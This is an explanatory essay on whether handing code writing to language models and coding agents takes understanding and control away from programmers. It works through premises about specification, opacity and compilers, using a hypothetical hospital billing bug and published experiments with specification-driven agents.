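# Whether Delegating Code Writing to Language Models Takes Control and Understanding Away from the Programmer

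## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from a request in ordinary English. Many professional programmers now leave most of the typing to them, and some leave them nearly everything between the request and the finished product. Engineers disagree about what a person gives up by working this way. Some see it as the latest in a long line of tools that spare programmers detail. Others hold that programmers learned what they were building by writing the code, and that a person who stops writing it ends up only describing software that something else makes.

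The second group has in mind cases like the following, which is invented but ordinary. An engineer at a hospital needs the billing software to handle patients with two insurers. She asks a coding agent to make the software claim the remainder of a bill from the second insurer once the first has paid its part. The agent works for twenty minutes, changes nine files and writes some tests, all of which pass. When she tries the feature on a $1,000 bill, the first insurer pays $700 and the software claims $300 from the second. She skims the changes and ships the feature that afternoon. A month later the second insurer complains that it has overpaid on several hundred bills. The engineer opens the code and does not recognise it. Her colleagues never read it, and nobody at the hospital can explain why the software does what it does.

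### Code, specifications and agents

Source code is the text of a program that a computer runs, written in a language such as Python or Java. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, in prose or in a formal notation. The engineer's one-sentence request was a specification with little detail. An implementation is the code that does what the specification requires, with every choice the specification left open settled.

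The last part of that definition matters most for what follows. Suppose that on some bills the first insurer sent a second notice two weeks later, correcting its payment from $700 to $750. The second insurer then owed $250. The engineer's request didn't mention corrections, and the program treated the correction as a new payment notice. It calculated a remainder of $250 and sent a second claim on top of the first one for $300, so the second insurer paid $550 when it owed $250. Nobody at the hospital chose that behaviour, and the tests missed it because the agent had written them only for bills with a single notice.

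*Djinnlang* (2026) describes an experimental programming language in which the programmer writes only specifications and a language model supplies the implementation. The system requires a proof that each specification is unambiguous, so the model has "no leeway on program semantics". It determines how the program computes its result, but not what the program computes. The hospital engineer's sentence would presumably have failed this check unless she added a rule for corrections. An ordinary request in plain English faces no such check, so it can leave some of what the program computes up to the model.

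A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *Agentic Programming* (2026), Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, describes how the programmer gives the agent a request, often with saved documents of guidelines. The agent then creates and modifies files, runs the code, checks the test results and continues, sometimes for a long time. When it stops, people review the code, the test results and any other checks they have set up.

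### Degrees of delegation

Agents are only one way of handing code to a model, and two people arguing about "AI coding" may well be picturing different ones.

The mildest form of delegation is completion, in which the model proposes the rest of the line or the next few lines, and the programmer accepts the proposal or keeps typing. In a further form, the programmer describes a problem in a chat window, gets a piece of code back and fits it into the program by hand. O'Reilly's *the end of programming as we know it* records a buzzword for this, "chat-oriented programming", or CHOP. In both cases, the programmer adds the code to the program one small piece at a time.

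In agentic programming, the agent changes the program directly. The programmer writes little or no code but still cares about it and reviews it, often in detail. Vibe coding omits this review. *Coding with AI* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who introduced it in early 2025 for the practice of stating what one wants and letting the model produce the program. Fowler distinguishes the two by whether people look at the code, which vibe coders do not, and they "forget that it even exists".

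The programmer's conduct determines which side of that line the work falls on. The tool and the share of code the model writes may be the same on both sides. The hospital engineer, who skimmed nine changed files before shipping them, was somewhere near the line. Chang and colleagues, who analysed 57 YouTube videos in which experienced practitioners discussed their work, arrange the field by how much engineering the human still does, from vibe coding (the least) through AI-assisted coding to agentic coding (the most). This order makes sense if directing agents well takes a good deal of engineering, even though an agent does far more of the work than an assistant does. Somebody has to split the system into tasks, hand them out and put the tested results together. The order used here, from completion to vibe coding, is instead based on how much of the code a person looks at before it goes into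 use.

At the leading AI firms, models now write most of the code. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic stated in its stock market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer there contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, all of it subject to engineers' approval.

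Elsewhere the share is probably lower, though nobody has measured it for the industry as a whole. EconoTimes also reports a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. This figure relies on memory, covers an earlier year, and includes code that people wrote with AI's help, so it is not directly comparable with the company figures.

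Such a percentage also doesn't show how much the engineers delegate. A firm where Claude writes nine tenths of the code might have engineers who read every line of it or engineers who read none. Katelyn Lesse, who leads Anthropic's platform engineering team, said in October 2026 that Claude writes all of her team's code, as Yang Liang reports for the Chinese news site DoNews in *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (2026). Her engineers design the systems and decide how to verify them. When they moved a large body of code from Python to Rust, they worked out how to confirm that the result was what they expected, and agents did the conversion and much of the detailed checking. On the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, Claude writes roughly 90% of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's view that nobody keeps a complete mental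 model of the program.

### The premises

Engineers who object to this way of working seldom lay their reasons out as a chain. Laid out as one, they come to this:

1. Programming is at its core the precise specification of domain knowledge.
2. Programmers reach that precision by writing code.
3. A language model is opaque, and it settles what the request left open.
4. A person who did not settle those choices does not understand the program.
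5. A person who does not understand the program cannot control its complexity, security or performance.

Conclusion: an engineer who delegates code writing to a language model becomes a business analyst.

In premise 1, domain knowledge means knowledge of the field the program serves, such as tax rules or hospital billing. According to the premise, the main difficulty in writing billing software is stating the billing rules exactly, including how to treat a late correction, and knowing Python's syntax is minor by comparison.

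Premise 2 concerns where the exactness comes from. It draws on an old picture of software work, which the programmer Dave Thomas, writing as pragdave, sketches in *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*. What people want is too far from what a machine can execute to get there in one step, so engineers divided the work into phases. Each phase refined the output of the previous one and made it more specific, until the result was code. On this picture, the code is the last and most detailed statement of what the program should do. A defender of premise 2 would add that writing the code forces the programmer to ask what it should do in particular cases. If the hospital engineer had written the feature by hand, she would have had to ask herself, at the line that handles a payment notice, whether one bill can have two payment notices.

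Premise 3 contains two claims. The first is that the model fills gaps, as it did with the correction. The second is that the model is "opaque", meaning that nobody can follow how it got from the request to this particular code. The argument depends on both, because a human contractor fills gaps too, but the client can ask what the contractor had in mind.

With premise 4 the argument passes from deciding to understanding. To understand a program, in the sense the argument requires, is to be able to explain why it behaves as it does and to change it without breaking it. The hospital engineer could do neither, and according to premise 4 the reason is that she had not made the choices herself. (Where a whole team is in her position, some engineers speak of "cognitive debt".)

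Premise 5 then moves from understanding to control. It names three quality constraints, which are requirements on how well a program works, not on what it computes. Complexity is how many parts the code has and how entangled they are, and it largely determines how hard the next change will be. Security is the program's resistance to deliberate misuse, and performance is its speed and its use of memory and computing power. The engineer's request mentioned none of these, so it left open whether the feature would handle ten thousand bills an hour and whether a clerk in another department could read the claims.

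A business analyst finds out and writes down what an organisation needs from software, and leaves the building to others. There is nothing shameful in that work, but the people who draw this conclusion mean it as a demotion. Their engineer still knows about hospital billing and describes it, but she is no longer responsible for what the machine does. Chang and colleagues list the developer's role as "code author" in traditional programming, and as "specification writer, reviewer, editor of AI suggestions" in the AI-based kinds. Writing specifications is close to an analyst's work, but reviewing and editing are not. A defender of the argument has to say that these two tasks achieve little in practice, because by premise 4 the reviewer does not understand what she is reviewing.

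Each step of the argument depends on earlier ones, so critics can reject it at several points, and which premise they reject matters. Someone who rejects premise 2 may think that an engineer can be as exact in prose as in Python, and so can delegate the code without delegating the thinking. Someone who rejects premise 4 allows that the engineer could understand the program afterwards by reading it. A critic who accepts everything up to premise 5 might still deny that control requires understanding, if tests and other checks can provide control.

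### Who makes the argument

Three writers come close to it in print, each by way of different premises.

Oskar Dudycz, a software engineer who writes the site Event-Driven, relies on premises 1 to 3 to argue against the proposal that engineers should write detailed specifications and have models generate the code from them. The proposal depends on people "writing precisely what we had in mind" and thinking before they act, and he is sarcastic about its prospects ("It's going to be great. Not."). He writes that those who want to call themselves engineers need more structure and more determinism, by which he means tools that give the same output for the same input. He grants that reviewing all generated code is unsustainable, but he thinks generating so much code is unsustainable too.

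The argument in *code is cheap*, an essay on the website of htmx, a software library for building web pages, depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. The essay argues that when a model generates code in bulk, "there is no understanding of that code", because no programmer wrote it slowly and painfully by hand. Programmers can then understand the code only by reading it, and they commonly find it harder to read another person's code than to write their own. The essay also considers the reply that programmers have never understood the output of their compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and calls the comparison a category error.

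*Stack Underflow*, an essay in the summer 2026 issue of The New Atlantis, reaches this conclusion or one very close to it. The writer, an engineer at a big technology company with more than ten years of coding experience, took a coding test partly for fun. The problem was simple, and the writer could have taught the solution but could not write it: "suddenly I can't build a tree in Java" (a tree is a basic way of arranging data that students learn early). The writer describes the engineer of the past as bricklayer, plumber and project supervisor in one, and today's engineer as a "mere commandant".

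The essay relies on premises 4 and 5. An agent sometimes produces code so tangled that it cannot untangle it, and an engineer who knows only how to direct agents then has nothing left to try. A start-up can throw the project away and start over, but a company with billions of lines of code cannot, and one failed release may cost it millions of dollars. However, the writer mostly mourns the loss of skill, a general ability to program that carries over to new code, whereas premise 4 is about understanding one program. The hospital engineer might have kept all her skill and still not known what was in those nine files.

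## Whether precise specification is the core of programming

Premise 1 is that the core of programming is specifying domain knowledge precisely, and premise 2 is that programmers reach that precision by writing code. Engineers were already arguing about both ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, in response to the hope that people would one day instruct computers in plain English, or state a problem and have a machine produce the program that solved it.

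### The older case

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks 1986), the classic text behind premise 1, divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from what the program has to do, including which data it keeps, how they relate, and what should happen in each case. Accidental difficulties, which are accidental in Aristotle's sense of not being inherent, come from the tools of the day, such as an awkward programming language or a slow machine. Brooks believed that the hard part was "the specification, design, and testing of this conceptual construct", and that putting it into a programming language was a much smaller part. At the hospital, the essential difficulty is that insurers sometimes correct a payment, which would be just as awkward to handle in Java or in English.

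Brooks concluded from this that a tool that removes all the accidental work can save only the time that work took. If it took half of the time, the job now takes half as long. For a tenfold gain, it must have taken nine tenths of the time, and he doubted that it did. *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), an essay by a web programmer, applies the same reasoning to language models, using a rule of thumb from an earlier book by Brooks that coding takes only a sixth of the time on a software task. On that figure, a model that wrote all the code instantly would make the whole task 1.2 times as fast.

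OpenAI's experience is hard to reconcile with such a low limit. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team there, at first three engineers and later seven, that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. The team estimates that this took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. The exact factor is unreliable, because nobody built the product by hand for comparison and OpenAI sells the agent. The agent also wrote the tests and documentation and did most of the reviewing, so it sped up far more than the coding. But if the gain was anywhere near tenfold, either about nine tenths of the team's usual work was accidental or the agent did some of the essential work as well. The second seems likely, at least in part. Writing a million lines of code involves deciding what should happen in a great many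 cases, and seven people can hardly have made all those decisions themselves.

Brooks also supports premise 1 less than he might seem to. He grouped design and testing with specification, and neither is domain knowledge. He also quoted David Parnas, another pioneer of software engineering, on "automatic programming", the old name for generating a program from a statement of the problem. Parnas called the phrase a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers then had. As Brooks summarised it, Parnas argued that people usually have to specify the method of solution and not just the problem. A clerk can know everything about hospital billing without knowing how to match ten thousand payment notices an hour to the right bills.

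Brooks named two exceptions, programs that sort data and programs that solve certain equations. In those fields a few parameters describe the problem, many methods exist, and analysts have worked out rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine extending this to ordinary software. Language models have extended it a long way. In *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, Breunig (2026) describes publishing whenwords, a software library that contains no code. It consists of a description, about 750 tests and a paragraph of instructions to paste into a coding agent. The agent then writes the library, which turns a timestamp into a phrase like "five hours ago", in whatever language the user names. Breunig described what the library should do, and the agent finds the method. Where that works, the person's job is closer to only stating the problem, so premise 1 is truer now than it was in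 1986.

The older source for premise 2 is the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, an essay from the late 1970s, he criticized people who blamed formal notation for the difficulty of programming and wanted to instruct machines in their native language. They assumed this would shift work from people to the machine. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because people and machines also have to communicate across the interface between them. A badly chosen interface can make more work for both, so he preferred narrow ones.

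He also thought formal notation rules out nonsense that is hard to avoid in ordinary language, where people easily make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". The hospital engineer's phrase "once the first insurer has paid its part" sounds complete until somebody has to turn it into a condition a program can check, such as whether a payment notice has arrived.

Dijkstra ended by guessing that machines people could program in their native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. They took more than forty years to make. Engineers now disagree about whether they are also difficult to use, in the sense that people have to work their way back to something like formal notation before they get what they want.

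### A specification that reads like code

Programmers have a joke, from a comic strip, that a specification precise enough to generate a program is already called "code". *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Gabriella Gonzalez, 2026) expands the joke into an argument, using an example from OpenAI.

One example is Symphony, a program that watches a team's task list and starts a coding agent on each open task. OpenAI published it as a specification in English, with a reference version in the programming language Elixir, and invited people to have their agents build it in any language.

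Gonzalez found that much of the specification was essentially code. One passage lists data fields with their types, and another gives the formula for how many more agents may start. A "cheat sheet" repeats the settings so that an agent can program that part quickly. A later section contains whole procedures in pseudocode, which has the structure of a program without the exact syntax of any language. She concludes that anyone who makes a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably has to turn it into code or something very like code, so the engineer does the same work in another format. She cites Dijkstra on narrow interfaces in support.

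Gonzalez then took up OpenAI's invitation and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, a language with far fewer users than Python or Java. The result had several bugs, which she had to prompt Claude to fix. After that it ran without error messages but still didn't work. When she gave it a sample task, creating a blank repository (an empty project), the agent it started kept running without making progress. OpenAI could add detail to prevent such failures, but the specification was already one sixth as long as the Elixir code, and if it kept growing it would end up like the map in Borges's story that was as large as the empire it showed. Even great detail may not be enough. YAML, a common format for settings files, has an extremely detailed specification with its own test suite, yet Gonzalez says the vast majority of programs that read YAML don't fully conform to it.

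Gonzalez also objects to haste. Engineers used to write specifications so that they would think before building anything, but a company that adopts them to save time has no patience for that. She thinks this is why Symphony's specification contains passages that look like a specification but lack any coherent purpose, and she suspects that an AI wrote them.

The figure of one sixth supports her argument less than she supposes. If Symphony's specification is code, it is code in a language that needs a sixth of the text, and higher-level languages have always offered savings of that sort. This is very nearly what Parnas said automatic programming would turn out to be. It supports her claim that specifying is still programming, but not her advice that people in a hurry are likely better off writing the code directly.

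Gonzalez's failed build is harder to interpret than the YAML example, in which programmers did not fully follow a detailed specification. A bug in her build may mean that the specification left something out or that the agent did not follow it. Gonzalez reports that people often tell her she would get better results in a more popular language. She answers that agents must then be unable to generalise reliably beyond their training data. That may be so, but it attributes the failure to the agent, and she was arguing that the specification was at fault.

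Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), who made Symphony, report better results than Gonzalez. In *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's announcement, they write that Codex built the Elixir version in one attempt and then succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. They used the results to find ambiguities in the specification and simplify the system. Their post came out six weeks after Gonzalez's essay, so their specification may have been clearer than the one she used. The popularity of the language may also explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it, because Elixir is itself a specialised language.

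### What a sentence leaves open

One line of Symphony's specification shows what precision adds. When an agent fails, Symphony waits a while and tries again, and it waits longer after each further failure. An engineer might ask for this in a few words: "retry with growing delays". Those words leave open the base (how long the first wait is), the growth (how fast the waits lengthen) and the cap (the longest wait allowed). The specification settles all of them with a formula:

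delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), 300,000) milliseconds

On the first attempt the exponent is 0, so the delay is 10,000 milliseconds, or 10 seconds. It then doubles each time until the sixth attempt, when doubling would give 320 seconds and the cap, 300 seconds unless someone changes the setting, takes over. Other rules fit the engineer's words equally well:

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
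|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symphony's formula | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | 80 s | 160 s | 300 s |
| Start at 10 s, add 10 s each time | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s | 50 s | 60 s |
| Start at 1 s, triple each time | 1 s | 3 s | 9 s | 27 s | 81 s | 243 s |

With the cap, Symphony waits five minutes on the twelfth attempt. Without it, the wait would be five hours and 41 minutes, even though the cap looks like the least important of these choices. Gonzalez is right about at least this line, because it would look much the same in Elixir or Python, and any vaguer wording would lose information.

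Each open choice also multiplies the number of programs that fit a request. If a request leaves ten independent questions unanswered, each with two reasonable answers, then 2^10, or 1,024, different programs fit it. The engineer receives one of them, but any of them would pass a check against her request.

Most of these differences may not matter to her. Lopopolo's team required its agent to check the shape of incoming data but let it choose how, and it apparently tended to use the Zod library. Symphony's specification also leaves some more important matters open, such as when an agent needs approval before it runs a command, but it labels them "implementation-defined", so a reader knows that somebody has to decide them. The hospital engineer's request didn't mark late corrections as undecided, because she hadn't thought of them.

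### Short specifications and familiar programs

A short specification can produce a working program, even though one with ten gaps leaves 1,024 candidates and might be expected to fail nearly every time. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) got a working coding agent from a specification of 926 words. He had a language model write the specification, which covered the agent's inputs, its error handling and the cycle in which it calls tools and looks at the results. He then gave the specification to Claude Code with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file", and the resulting agent worked without any edits. When he gave this new agent the same specification and instruction, it wrote another working agent. He checked both agents by hand against the specification.

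Monperrus concludes that engineers should treat the specification as the thing to keep and review, since they can regenerate the code. In his view, a good specification describes what the program does, not how, and a sentence that names a data structure or a library is probably too low-level. By that standard, a fair amount of Symphony's specification is too low-level. He also suggests giving the specification to two engineers, or two models, and treating any difference in how the resulting programs behave as a sign of ambiguity.

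Monperrus and Gonzalez set different tests, which helps explain why their results, published in the same month, seem to contradict each other. Monperrus compared his programs with the specification, and he advises readers to treat whatever it doesn't describe as deliberately undefined, so a gap in the specification could not count as a failure. Gonzalez wanted her program to carry out a task. Monperrus's first agent also carried out a substantial one when it wrote the second agent. He grants that 926 words make a simple specification, that nobody knows how the technique scales to very long ones, and that older or smaller models fail at it.

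The kind of program probably mattered as well. By 2026 coding agents were familiar software, and most of them run on the same basic cycle, so the term "coding agent" supplied much of the detail that the 926 words left out. Monperrus did not test this with a specification of the same length for an unfamiliar program, but an older, smaller experiment comes close to such a test.

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, described an example on his site Essence of Software in the days of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. He asked for code that would connect "nodes" and associate "items" with them. He meant users and posts in a social network but didn't say so. The model made the connections one-way, so if Ann befriended Bob, she could read his posts but he couldn't read hers. A small change to the wording of one phrase made the connections mutual. When Jackson asked again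 and said he wanted the "friend concept in a social media app", the model made friendship mutual from the start and added a rule that people can read their own posts. He wanted that rule, though he hadn't asked for it and it strictly broke his specification, which gave access only to the writer's friends.

In another trial, Jackson showed the model one entry from his father's family-tree file, full of lines such as "chld 02 0505 0014". Given no explanation, the model correctly inferred that this line meant a second child, number 0505, whose other parent was number 0014. Jackson called domain knowledge the model's "secret sauce" and asked what would happen in fields where it had less.

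If the model guesses at random on each of the ten open questions, it gives the answers the engineer would have wanted to all ten once in 1,024 tries. If it is right 95% of the time on each question, it gets all ten right in about 60% of cases, and at 99% it does so in about 90%. Familiarity doesn't reduce the number of candidate programs, but it makes the model far more likely to produce the wanted one. Long lists of gaps are still unsafe, because with a hundred open questions, a model that is right 99% of the time on each gets at least one wrong in nearly two cases out of three.

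This would explain why experienced people have changed their minds. In Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026), an engineer with several decades of experience writes that he would have agreed with the comic strip until about late 2025. He had watched one tool after another fail because people had to specify everything meticulously, which amounted to programming. Now, he writes, "reasonably imprecise descriptions" can get people very close to the system they had in mind. In a discussion of Gonzalez's essay on Hacker News, a commenter argued that people who ask for a to-do list app often have no detailed wishes that a program could violate, and are happy with anything better than they had imagined. Gonzalez replied that it isn't even clear that agents can reliably rearrange what is in their training data.

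A current model can surely supply a lot of information about billing for patients with two insurers, and this may include the fact that insurers correct payments. It is much less likely to have information about how this hospital's main insurer sends its corrections. Lopopolo observes that whatever an agent can't find while it works, such as knowledge in people's heads or old chat messages, effectively doesn't exist for it. Premise 1 therefore needs a narrower reading. Much domain knowledge is public, and nobody has to specify it to a model that already has it. The engineer has to specify what is local, unusual, or a matter of what her employer wants.

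More text won't necessarily get that part across. Lopopolo's team tried putting all its guidance into one large instruction file, but abandoned the approach. The file crowded out the task, its rules went out of date, and the agent lost track of what mattered because everything was marked important. A short table of contents with pointers to more detailed documents worked better.

### How a specification becomes precise

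Premise 1 counts against the argument it belongs to. If the core of programming is saying exactly what the program must do, then an engineer who does this and delegates the rest has kept the core. She has given up the part that Brooks thought accidental. One could still call her a business analyst, but only in a sense in which programmers were always business analysts who also wrote the code.

Premise 2 is the one open to dispute. Perhaps people can't state exactly what a program must do until they have tried to write it. If so, an engineer who gives up the writing also becomes less able to specify the program, and the conclusion may still hold.

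Many experienced programmers say that a specification is hard to get right before writing the code. In *Conversation* (Joshi and Fowler, 2025), Unmesh Joshi, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls a first specification "at best a hypothesis". In his account, a programmer thinks a bit, writes a bit, steps back and revises, making many small decisions along the way, such as what to call a function or whether two things belong together. The design takes shape through these decisions, so a person who tries to put everything into a prompt has to guess at the design in advance. Kent Beck, the programmer best known for test-driven development, said on the Feedforward Member Podcast that getting the specification right up front works only if you learn nothing and nothing changes. In *A Blast from the Past*, Tornhill argues that implementation is an essential part of finding out what the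 plan should be, rather than merely the execution of a known plan.

People already held this view in the 1980s. In their 1982 paper *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer disagreed with colleagues who wanted the specification complete before anyone started to build. Brooks went further and argued that clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it. He wrote that much of the essence of programming is "the debugging of the specification".

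This evidence is testimony rather than experiment, but it comes from people who disagree about much else, and it fits the cases above. Kotliarskyi and colleagues built Symphony before they wrote its specification. Their first version was a single Codex session that checked the task list and started other agents, which worked but not reliably. They built a second version in their main project, and extracted the specification that Gonzalez read only after teams across OpenAI had begun to use it. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Breunig's library, when users who had read it closely told him that one of his tests contradicted his own rounding rule. He had thought of specifications and tests as the inputs and code as the output, but he came to see a loop in which "implementing the code helps us improve our spec".

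The larger projects he surveyed are less of an exception than they appear. Their makers had agents rebuild well-known tools, including Python, from specifications and tests, with considerable success. But the tests came from the existing projects, where people had been adding to them for years. Somebody had already made those specifications precise, largely by writing code and seeing it fail.

However, Codex wrote Symphony, including the early versions from which its makers learned what they wanted, because the team had ruled out human-written code. Brooks's own remedy for vague requirements was a quick prototype that clients could try, and it made no difference to them who had typed it. These cases support the claim that people need to see a running version before they know what to ask for, but they are much weaker evidence on whether people need to have written that version themselves.

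Defenders of delegation build on this. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, promotes spec-driven development, in which people maintain a specification and agents derive the code from it. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) accepts that engineers almost never know all the requirements at the start, and thinks critics like Dijkstra overlooked this when they complained that English is imprecise. His engineers have an agent build from an early draft of the specification, then see what is wrong and revise the draft. This cycle can run much faster than it did when people wrote the code. Fowler remembers a boss in the 1980s who told him off for not triple-checking his code before compiling it. He found he was faster when he let the machine find the errors, and he sees language models as a natural next step that provides feedback on vague ideas.

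Jackson's family tree is a small example of such learning. The generated program drew the tree correctly, but the drawing was too large and had too many crossing lines for anyone to read. He had asked for a picture of the tree, and he learned from the result that he needed a layout by generations, which turned out to be a hard problem in itself. He would have learned the same thing from a program he wrote himself, but it would have happened later.

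Joshi also finds this useful. He asks models for quick alternatives and has them rewrite code in another language to see the idea differently. But he keeps the central design work for himself, because he thinks a person who only reviews generated code misses the thinking that happens while writing it. A reviewer also sees the code only after the decisions have been made, when objections have less effect.

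Berry and Wing (1984) offered an explanation that fits both positions. They looked at two methods that had produced good software, writing a specification first and writing a prototype first. They proposed that both methods made the programmer think the problem through carefully twice, and that perhaps this mattered most. If they were right, delegation is harmless when the programmer still thinks the problem through a second time, by trying out versions or in some other way, but harmful when she leaves that to the model.

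The hospital engineer tried the generated version only on a bill with a single payment notice. A run on last month's real notices would have revealed the double claims within minutes. Writing the feature by hand might have revealed them too, though many programmers would have written the line that handles a notice without wondering whether a second one could follow. Testing and writing code by hand catch different mistakes. Testing covers only the cases people try, but those cases can reveal facts that nobody in the room knew. Writing the code exposes the programmer to every choice in it, though she may not stop to think about each one.

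Premise 2 is therefore too strong. Programmers can reach precision without writing the code, but writing it used to make them face the open choices, and those who delegate need another way to do so. Breunig has built a prototype tool for this, called Plumb. When a programmer tries to save a set of changes, Plumb reads them together with the conversation that led to them, lists the decisions that she and the agent made, and blocks the save until she has approved, edited or rejected each one. It then updates the specification to match. He has used it mainly on Plumb itself and says it is untested on large projects. If it had worked as intended at the hospital, the engineer would have seen on her list that the program treats every notice as a new payment.

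## Whether a language model hides more than a compiler does

Premise 3 is that a language model is opaque and that it settles what the request left open. Many defenders of delegation accept both claims but reply that programmers have used such a tool, the compiler, since the 1950s. A compiler makes many choices that the programmer never sees. Suppose one line of the hospital's software subtracts the first insurer's payment from the bill. The compiler chooses which registers (small, fast storage slots inside the processor) will hold the two amounts and which of several instructions will do the subtraction, and it may copy the calculation into every place that uses it. Hardly anybody reads the machine code that results. According to O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, very few people now need assembly language, the readable form of machine code, and they need it for a few tricky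 jobs such as writing device drivers.

Scidonia's *Code Will Become Opaque* explicitly compares language models to compilers. It argues that nobody writes machine code any more, that much of the code companies ship is already opaque to them, and that the remaining question is whether they accept it safely. If the hospital engineer is allowed to ship machine code she can't read, she should presumably also be allowed to ship Python she hasn't read.

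An essay published on the htmx website calls comparing language models to compilers a category error, for three reasons. Models, unlike compilers, are nondeterministic by design. Programmers keep the source code they give a compiler, but they usually don't keep their prompts. And a model can produce any kind of software, whereas a compiler produces only machine code. A tool could have any one of these features without the others, so it helps to separate the things people mean by "opaque".

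### Four meanings of "opaque"

Someone who calls a model opaque may mean that nobody can inspect how it got from the request to the code, or that the same request can produce different code on different days. She may also mean that no rule determines what the code must do, so nobody can show that the model broke the rule. Or she may mean that people keep the code but throw the request away, so later readers can't find out what anyone asked for.

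Compilers are only one of the things programmers rely on without reading. They also use libraries that strangers wrote, and they hire contractors.

| | Can people inspect the process? | Same request, same result? | Does a rule fix what the result must do? | Do people keep the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Yes | Nearly always | Yes, with gaps in some languages | Yes |
| Third-party library | Only the finished code, if published | Until the next version | In part, through its documentation | Sometimes, in the project's records |
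| Human contractor | No, but the client can ask | No | In part, through the contract | Usually |
| Coding agent | No, beyond a log of its steps | No | No, unless somebody adds one | Often not |

The coding agent is the worst in this comparison, though the library and the contractor are closer to it than to the compiler. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on Imperial College London's website, notes that developers rarely audit the thousands of lines in a library. They rely on a short description, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions, and an update may break even those within days. Long before language models, therefore, programmers were shipping loosely specified code they had not read. But thousands of other people run a popular library and report its faults, an advantage the hospital's nine files lack.

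Compilers also settle things that the programmer left open. In C, adding two signed integers can give a number too large to store, and the C standard doesn't define what happens then. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) considers what a model should do when someone asks it to translate such code into Python. The model can't translate it exactly without knowing what the original programmer expected. She may have known that the numbers would never get so large, or she may have seen in the machine code what her compiler did and relied on it elsewhere. But the C standard lists these undefined cases, and careful programmers learn to avoid them, while no such list exists for an English sentence.

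The last column shows that programmers treat a model's output differently from a compiler's. A programmer can delete machine code and regenerate it from the source, but *English Isn't a Programming Language* observes that people who prompt models save the generated code, because the same prompt might give a different program next time. Spec-driven development is an attempt to change that habit.

### Three thought experiments

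Models choose each next word partly at random, but a user can often turn the randomness off or fix the random numbers in advance, so that the same prompt always returns the same code. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* uses a short script to make a small model give the same output each time. With such a model, the hospital engineer would have received the same nine files on every attempt, with the same double claim in them. She could have kept her sentence and regenerated the program from it, as long as nobody changed the model. But she still couldn't have told from the sentence what the program did.

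The same essay describes the reverse, a compiler that picks registers at random. Its machine code would differ from one run to the next, but programmers could still rely on it because every version would do what the source code requires. The essay argues that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't", where semantics are the rules that fix what each piece of code does. Java's rules fill an 892-page document, and if a Java program doesn't follow them, the fault is in the Java tools and somebody can repair it. When a prompt produces the wrong program, there may be no comparable fault to report. Determinism is therefore the least important of the reasons, although htmx lists it first and skeptics seem to cite it most.

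The rules also let a programmer find mistakes. O'Reilly notes that when a C or Python program misbehaves, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have found a bug in the compiler, so she can look for the mistake in what she wrote. The hospital engineer could not have found the double claim by rereading her sentence, because it wasn't there.

The hospital could instead have hired a contractor whose mind was as closed as a model's. He would have worked from the same one-sentence request, answered no questions, and delivered nine files a week later. Another contractor would have written different files. The hospital might still hire him, since the contract settles part of what the code must do and the hospital can refuse to pay. On anything the contract and the customs of the trade don't settle, his work would be as unpredictable as the agent's, and he might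 well have claimed twice too.

Contractors do answer questions, which was supposed to set them apart from models. The useful answer in this case would have been "I assumed one notice per bill". The client could get that from a list of the contractor's assumptions, without knowing what went on in his head. An agent can write such a list too, and Breunig's Plumb is an attempt to make it do so. Neither list is likely to be complete, because people and models both make assumptions without noting them. Not being able to see how a contractor or model reasons is therefore a drawback, but clients have always accepted it in the people they hire.

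In the last case, a model supplies a proof with every program. Somebody states in a formal language what the program must do, the model writes the program and a mathematical proof that it does so, and a separate checker checks each step of the proof. The process is still closed and the code may still be different every time, but neither matters much because every program that passes has the stated property. People read only the formal statement, which the engineer also has to keep because the proof means nothing without it. Adam Langley, a cryptography engineer, argues in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) that if the statement is right, all that matters in principle is that a proof of it exists.

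Premise 3 therefore relies on the wrong kind of opacity. Programmers can reasonably leave a compiler's output unread chiefly because a rule fixes what the output must do. A prompt supplies no such rule, but people can add one without examining the model's internals.

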